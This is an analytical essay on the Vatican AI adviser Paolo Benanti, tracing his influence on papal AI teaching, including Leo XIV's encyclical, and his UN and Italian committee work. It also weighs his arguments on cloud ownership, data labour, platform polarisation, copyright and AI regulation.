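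In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He praised the Rome Call and described algor-ethics as a kind of ethical moderation of algorithms. He argued that although cultures rank values differently, they can still agree on principles for settling dilemmas. This aim is more cautious and more realistic than the universal language of moral value that Benanti had called for in 2018.

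Another passage of the G7 speech is stronger evidence of Benanti's influence. After speaking of a "techno-human condition", Francis made Benanti's point about tools and repeated his reversal of Gehlen, in the same order as in Benanti's keynote at the Vatican in January 2023. Only the ending differs slightly, as Francis says that human beings are open to what lies beyond them instead of speaking of a surplus. The phrase "techno-human condition" alone would prove little, since the American scholars Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz had used it as a book title in 2011. But popes usually have help with such speeches, and this passage is hard to explain unless Benanti, or someone working from his text, provided some of that help.

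### Leo XIV and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter that ranks among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published the new encyclical on 25 May. In paragraph 107, Leo XIV argues that making machines moral, or "alignment", is not enough if a few people decide what the morality is.

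This is a serious objection to algor-ethics in its narrow sense. Suppose a company wrote a complete table of values and built a chatbot that followed it without error. The engineers would have done everything Benanti asked of them in his early interviews, but Leo's complaint would still stand, because the company chose the values. Better engineering could even make matters worse, since a machine that follows its instructions perfectly gives more power to whoever issues them.

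The Rome Call contains part of an answer. Its signatories wanted political decision-makers, intergovernmental organisations, researchers, academics and non-governmental organisations to reach a consensus on which principles to build into AI. The list omits ordinary users and technology companies, although two technology companies were among the first to sign. The signatories did not describe how these groups would reach a consensus, or what a company should do in the meantime.

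The objection applies much less to the broad sense of algor-ethics, because that sense already includes the question of what algorithms are for and who benefits from them. Benanti had been moving in this direction before the encyclical, as his 2025 lecture on Amazon's deleted books shows. Leo's argument corrects the 2018 project if anyone treats that project as complete, and it extends the later one towards the question of who holds power.

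Leo had also made a different criticism, which applies more to the Rome Call than to Benanti. In September 2025, as Catholic News Service reported, he told the Pontifical Academy of Theology that an ethical approach to AI is not enough without an account of what a human being is. Benanti has offered such an account since at least 2016. The Call gives only a limited one, drawn from human rights law, and some signatories would probably not have signed if it had given a fuller, Christian one.

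Benanti himself does not see the encyclical as a correction. He told Decode39 that it was the culmination of the journey that began with the Rome Call, and that in it the Church's highest teaching authority adopts what its academic and diplomatic institutions had developed. He worked in those institutions, so he has an obvious interest in that reading. His more detailed comments suggest a larger change. He names the "technocratic paradigm", Francis's term for a logic of control and efficiency, as the hinge of the whole encyclical, and in the interview he uses "algor-ethics" only for the Rome Call.

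He also draws demands about ownership and government from the encyclical that no designer could meet by improving an algorithm. The six principles of 2020 contain no such demands. Catholic teaching holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, and Benanti concludes that a few private companies cannot treat data and platforms as their exclusive property. He also argues from subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, that algorithmic decisions affecting communities should be under democratic control.

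Benanti says he had the honour of contributing to the journey that led to the encyclical, but he does not claim to have drafted it. His contribution could have been anything from comments on a draft to years of conferences. The Vatican does not usually name the people who help write an encyclical, so his prominence as a commentator on this one is not evidence that he helped write it.

### The new AI commission

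On 16 May 2026, the day after Leo signed the encyclical, the Vatican announced an interdicasterial commission on AI. Its members are four dicasteries, or Vatican departments (doctrine, culture and education, communication, and human development), and three papal academies (for Life, of Sciences, and of Social Sciences).

The commission first met on 17 June. In *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which coordinates the work for the first year, reported that members shared what they were already doing and discussed possible next steps, such as a survey of existing projects and guidelines on the use of AI within the Holy See. Members cited the Rome Call as part of the work so far, but the published account mentions no plan to check on its signatories. Guidelines for the Vatican's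 own offices might be easier to enforce than the Call, because the Church employs the people who work there. Vatican City's civil administration has had binding AI rules since 2025.

The dicastery names only one participant, its prefect, Cardinal Michael Czerny. Benanti belongs to the Academy for Life, one of the seven member bodies, and could take part through it, but there is no public sign that he does. The RenAIssance Foundation, where he holds his most specific responsibility for AI, is not a member.

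## His seats on UN and Italian bodies, and his case about who controls AI

Benanti's government and UN posts are easier to check than his advice to popes, because such committees have public mandates and usually publish their recommendations. He has held at least five of these posts since 2018. But almost everything the committees produced is collective work, so the record seldom shows what he contributed beyond his endorsement.

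### The UN advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to advise on how countries could govern AI together. He appointed 39 members, who served in a personal capacity, and Benanti was the only Italian among them. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Executives from Microsoft and OpenAI also had seats. *Paolo Benanti: "the problem of AI is complexity"* (2026), an interview in Omnes magazine, wrongly describes Benanti as the body's chair in its introduction. Decode39 still listed him as a member in 2026, long after the body had finished its work.

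The members published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They had examined seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. They made seven recommendations: an independent scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a common framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They decided not to propose an international agency for now.

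The UN General Assembly carried out the first two proposals in August 2025, when it created the scientific panel and the dialogue. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, with the United States voting against. The advisers had wanted a dialogue twice a year, but the Assembly scheduled one meeting for 2026 and one for 2027. The UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which resembles the proposed AI office but has a wider remit.

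Governments were more cautious about money and data. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted days after the report, they asked Guterres only for voluntary ways to finance AI training and expertise in poorer countries. They referred data to a working group on data governance in general. For someone worried about who controls AI, the report's recommendations on money and data were the more important ones, because a country without computing power could still have to rent its AI from abroad even if it attended every dialogue.

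The report has no signed chapters, and nothing in it can be traced to Benanti. It expresses concern for countries without a voice, as he does, but most of the other members could claim the same concern.

### The Italian posts

Benanti got his first government seat in late 2018, when the Ministry of Economic Development chose him as one of 30 experts to propose a national AI strategy. The group published 82 recommendations in July 2020. In November 2021, by which time Italy had changed governments twice since his appointment, ministers adopted 24 policies for 2022 to 2024 that a smaller working group had drafted. Benanti later joined the 14-member committee, led by the computer scientist Gianluigi Greco, that wrote the strategy for 2024 to 2026. It covers research, public administration, business and training.

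Benanti's most visible post is chair of the Commission on AI for Information, which he took over after a political row. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary responsible for publishing in the prime minister's office, had set up the commission in October 2023 under Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister. In early January 2024 Amato criticised the government's direction in a newspaper interview. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni then told a press conference that his appointment had not been her initiative, and Amato resigned the same day. Barachini named Benanti the next day. The row showed how little independence the post carries, since the prime minister's public disavowal was enough to make the chair leave. Benanti started on better terms with Meloni, and within two weeks he was sitting in on her meeting with Bill Gates, according to the Associated Press.

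The commission dealt with disinformation, copyright and journalists' jobs. Benanti told Omnes it had concluded that journalists have a fundamental role in democracy and can exist only if a publishing industry can pay them. If a chatbot summarises a newspaper's investigation well enough, readers have no reason to visit the newspaper, and the publisher loses the income that paid for the investigation.

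Parliament did little about that problem in Italy's AI law of September 2025. The law required that the use of AI in news respect pluralism and freedom of expression, and it made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. On copyright, it confirmed that AI developers may copy and analyse works to which they have lawful access unless the owner has opted out, which was already the European rule. It gave publishers no new right to payment. A large newspaper group can offer to lift its opt-out for a fee, but a local paper has much less to bargain with because a model loses almost nothing without its articles.

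The same law created a labour ministry observatory on AI in the workplace, and Decode39 lists Benanti as chair of its ethics committee. It is too early to judge the committee's results. Benanti's view of work relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many intellectual tasks are easier for machines than simple physical ones. He told Omnes that a calculator that does square roots costs €1, while a robotic hand that can stir a coffee costs at least €150,000. He infers that the best-paid jobs will go first, and that the resulting tension could damage democracy.

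The inference about pay doesn't follow, because a secretary works with words and numbers as much as a banker does. In 2023 the International Labour Organization found that clerical work was the most exposed to generative AI. If modestly paid office workers lose their jobs before bankers do, the political consequences could be quite different from what Benanti expects.

### Owning the software and the cloud

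Since about 2025, Benanti has talked in public mostly about power. According to Kathpress, he said in September 2026 that everyone is part of the game but does not decide its rules, and that he fears the people who control AI, not the technology. He makes the same point about ownership with his examples of the licensed phone and the deleted e-books.

He put the argument to scientists in a *Nature* article in June 2026. Zeale's *Pope Leo’s encyclical deserves serious attention from the scientific community* quotes him as calling *Magnifica Humanitas* "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf". He wrote that the ability to shape how AI systems reason, what they optimise for and whose values they embed is a political issue. He also pointed out that some jurisdictions use predictive algorithms in sentencing and policing, and that defendants there cannot opt out.

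The concentration he describes is real. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which many companies and governments run their software. An example of the power this gives them, though not one of Benanti's, came in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Many people who share Benanti's worries probably welcomed the decision, but Microsoft made it under its own terms of service, without a court or a parliament, and could use the same power against a hospital or a newspaper.

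His argument is weaker for models that people can download. Meta, DeepSeek and others have published the weights of language models, the numbers a model learns in training. No company can remotely delete a copy on someone else's computer. Users therefore escape the licence holder's control, but they still depend on the developer's choice of training data and, for large models, on expensive hardware.

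Benanti claims too much when he explains why the Church had to speak. He wrote in *Nature* that when the Church uses its full teaching authority on a social question, it is often because universities, parliaments and scientific academies have been unable or unwilling to act, and he cited the encyclicals that responded to Nazism, Stalinism and fascism. Those are awkward precedents because the Church itself was slow to act. Pius XI published his encyclical against the Italian Fascists in 1931, nine years after Mussolini took power, and his letter on Nazi Germany in 1937, four years after the Holy See signed a treaty with Hitler's government. On AI, the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Benanti and his UN colleagues published their report a month later, both before Leo became pope. Secular institutions had noticed the problem but struggled to get powerful states and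 companies to accept a remedy, and an encyclical faces the same difficulty.

### Data work in former colonies

Benanti applies the same argument to the people who prepare data for AI companies. He told the Associated Press that the best Western AI tools are "trained with underpaid workers from English-speaking former colonies". He said he did not want people to remember this period as the time when the West extracted cognitive resources from the global South.

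The best-known evidence supports him. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and sexually abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor called Sama, for take-home pay of about 1.32 to 2 dollars an hour. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to detect such material. Sama gave a higher range of 1.46 to 3.74 dollars. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the value of the finished product, in which the workers had no stake.

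McKeown (2026) reports in *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* that the theologian Léocadie Lushombo praised Leo's inclusion of care for digital workers in the encyclical as "prophetic" and urged people to care about how their use of AI affects others.

But Benanti's sentence describes only part of the work. Companies train language models mainly on text that people wrote for other purposes, and then add human labelling. They now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult examples, often for high hourly pay. The claim of underpayment is therefore well supported for content labelling in countries such as Kenya, but not as a general description of how companies make their best models. The history of empire does help explain where the low-paid work went, because a company that needs low-cost readers of English will look in places where British or American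 rule established the language.

### Platforms and polarisation

Benanti's *The Collapse of Babel*, first published in Italian in 2024, is about the end of the hopes people once had for the internet. One of its theses, as Omnes summarises it, is that recommendation algorithms reinforce people's own ideas and discard other people's, so there is less dialogue and each side knows less about what the other thinks.

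Experiments have mostly not supported this mechanism. During the 2020 US election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the Facebook feeds of about 23,000 users. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave other users a chronological feed instead of Meta's algorithmic one. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation over about three months. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they reordered people's X feeds for ten days. Participants who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

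So platforms may divide people more by showing them hostility than by hiding the other side. Benanti may therefore be right that platforms increase polarisation but wrong about how. That would change the remedy, because adding opposing views to a feed could make matters worse if those views are insulting. Short experiments on individuals also cannot rule out slower effects, such as politicians learning that anger gets them an audience.

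His comparison of platforms with newspapers is stronger. He asked Omnes why a court can try an editor over an article while the algorithm that chooses what people read is "free of everything". Italian law can hold an editor responsible for failing to prevent an offence in the paper, whereas platforms have broad protection for what their users post. But "free of everything" overstates the case in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and offer a feed that does not use profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Benanti does not discuss the risk that platforms with the full liability of an editor would have good reason to delete lawful content, because they could be sued over any of a billion posts.

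### Who may train on whose work

Benanti's views on data are in tension. His commission's conclusion about paying journalists suggests that AI companies should pay publishers for their articles. But he also objects to a few private companies owning data exclusively, an objection that could also apply to media groups with large archives. His warning that incomplete data lead to exclusion also supports access, because a model trained without a country's books and newspapers will probably serve that country badly.

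Australia has been arguing about this choice since August 2025. That month the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* summarises the argument for an exception, made by some in the technology sector, that copyright is holding up the development of AI. Artists, music bodies and publishers condemned the idea, as Southern Cross University reported, and the government rejected it in October 2025.

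A year later ministers were considering other changes. *Se l'Australia diventa un paradiso per violare il copyright* (Terao, 2026) describes one option, in which AI companies would pay a set amount into a central fund for Australian authors, and anyone who objects to the use of their work would have to opt out. Copyright follows the law of the country where the copying takes place, so a company that trained its models in Australia could use works from all over the world. A Kenyan novelist's book could then be used for training without the novelist receiving anything from the fund. That would be closer to what Benanti calls extraction than anything that would happen to Australian authors.

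In defence of the change, The Strategist's *Australia's AI moment requires a copyright compromise* argues that a fund would pay creators while investment in data centres brought innovation and strategic influence. It cites a YouGov survey in which 61% supported changing the rules and 15% wanted to keep them. But the question combined the change with support for Australian creators and new investment, so the survey does not show how many people would accept the change without those benefits. AI companies add that they could go to more accommodating countries, and that democracies need to stay ahead of China.

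Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that if every developer has to buy licences, only the richest companies will be able to train large models. This argument is harder for Benanti to dismiss, because strict copyright could then increase the concentration of power he wants to reduce.

The copyright owners reply that the fund would take away their right to refuse. In a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published by the News Media Alliance (2026), they argue that opt-outs have not worked in the European Union. That criticism applies equally to the Italian law. They also write that the United States does not allow unrestricted use of copyrighted work for training without negotiation. This claim is too simple because, in two cases in 2025, American judges found that training on books was fair use on the facts before them, although one judge held that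 building a library of pirated copies was not.

The dispute was still open in November 2026, when a former head of Australia's competition authority called for licensing negotiations or court intervention (Australasian Lawyer, *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*, 2026). Licensing would suit Benanti's commission best, if small publishers could negotiate together. It would do less for his hope that data should serve everyone, unless public institutions and small developers paid less for access.

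CathNews applied the phrase "economic colonialism" to Anthropic's private request for up to five gigawatts of data-centre capacity in New South Wales, three times Australia's current total. The comparison seems strained because Australia is a rich democracy that had turned down the mining exception a year earlier and can turn down a data centre too. It would fit better in a country that needs the investment too badly to refuse.

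### Rules for use and rules for ownership

Benanti wants laws to regulate AI. He dismisses leaving AI to companies' own ethical standards as "more an abdication of responsibility than governance", in words Zeale quotes from *Nature*, and he considers scientists complicit if they claim to be neutral. He told the Associated Press that regulating AI means keeping it compatible with democracy and need not limit its development. He also thinks a moratorium is unrealistic, because too much money is at stake and neither China nor the United States would trust the other to observe it.

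His most useful suggestion is to regulate AI systems according to their use. In the Omnes interview he describes a coffee factory that picks out mouldy beans with deep learning, a method whose results are hard to explain. At worst, the factory throws away some good coffee. A hospital could use the same kind of algorithm to decide which emergency patient to treat first, where a mistake nobody can explain may kill a patient. European lawmakers took a similar approach in the AI Act, which classes emergency triage as a high-risk use and puts almost no requirements on bean sorting.

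Premier Christian News reports that Benanti compares such rules to traffic laws. The comparison works for dangerous uses of AI, but much less well for his complaint about power. Traffic laws can limit how fast people drive, but they would not help much if three companies owned most of the roads and could close them to anyone they liked.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is more specific about that problem. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), he welcomes Leo's intervention and proposes remedies including antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them. Such measures would change who owns AI and what its owners build. Benanti's call for democratic control over algorithms has a similar aim, but he has not said which companies a government should break up, what they should have to share, or who would pay for a public alternative.

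Others doubt that anyone knows enough to regulate AI yet. Benanti argued in the newsletter *Transformer* that there is a moral imperative to keep AI from ever becoming humanity's master. One reader replied that rules written under deep uncertainty may create only the appearance of control, and asked whether it would be better to observe first and regulate once patterns of harm are clear. Waiting might be reasonable for a new shopping assistant, but it is a bad policy for the bioweapons that Benanti warned about in CNA's *Pope Francis’ AI adviser, experts raise concerns about artificial intelligence* (2025), because the first clear case could kill a great many people.

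For ordinary harms, Benanti argues that waiting does damage of its own. He told Decode39 that every year without adequate governance consolidates differences in power and makes them harder to correct. This is plausible, because a ministry that has kept its records on one company's cloud for ten years will find it slow and expensive to leave. That kind of dependence is harder to undo than a harmful use of AI, which a government can ban at almost any time. His point about timing therefore supports acting early on ownership more than it supports the traffic rules he usually asks for.
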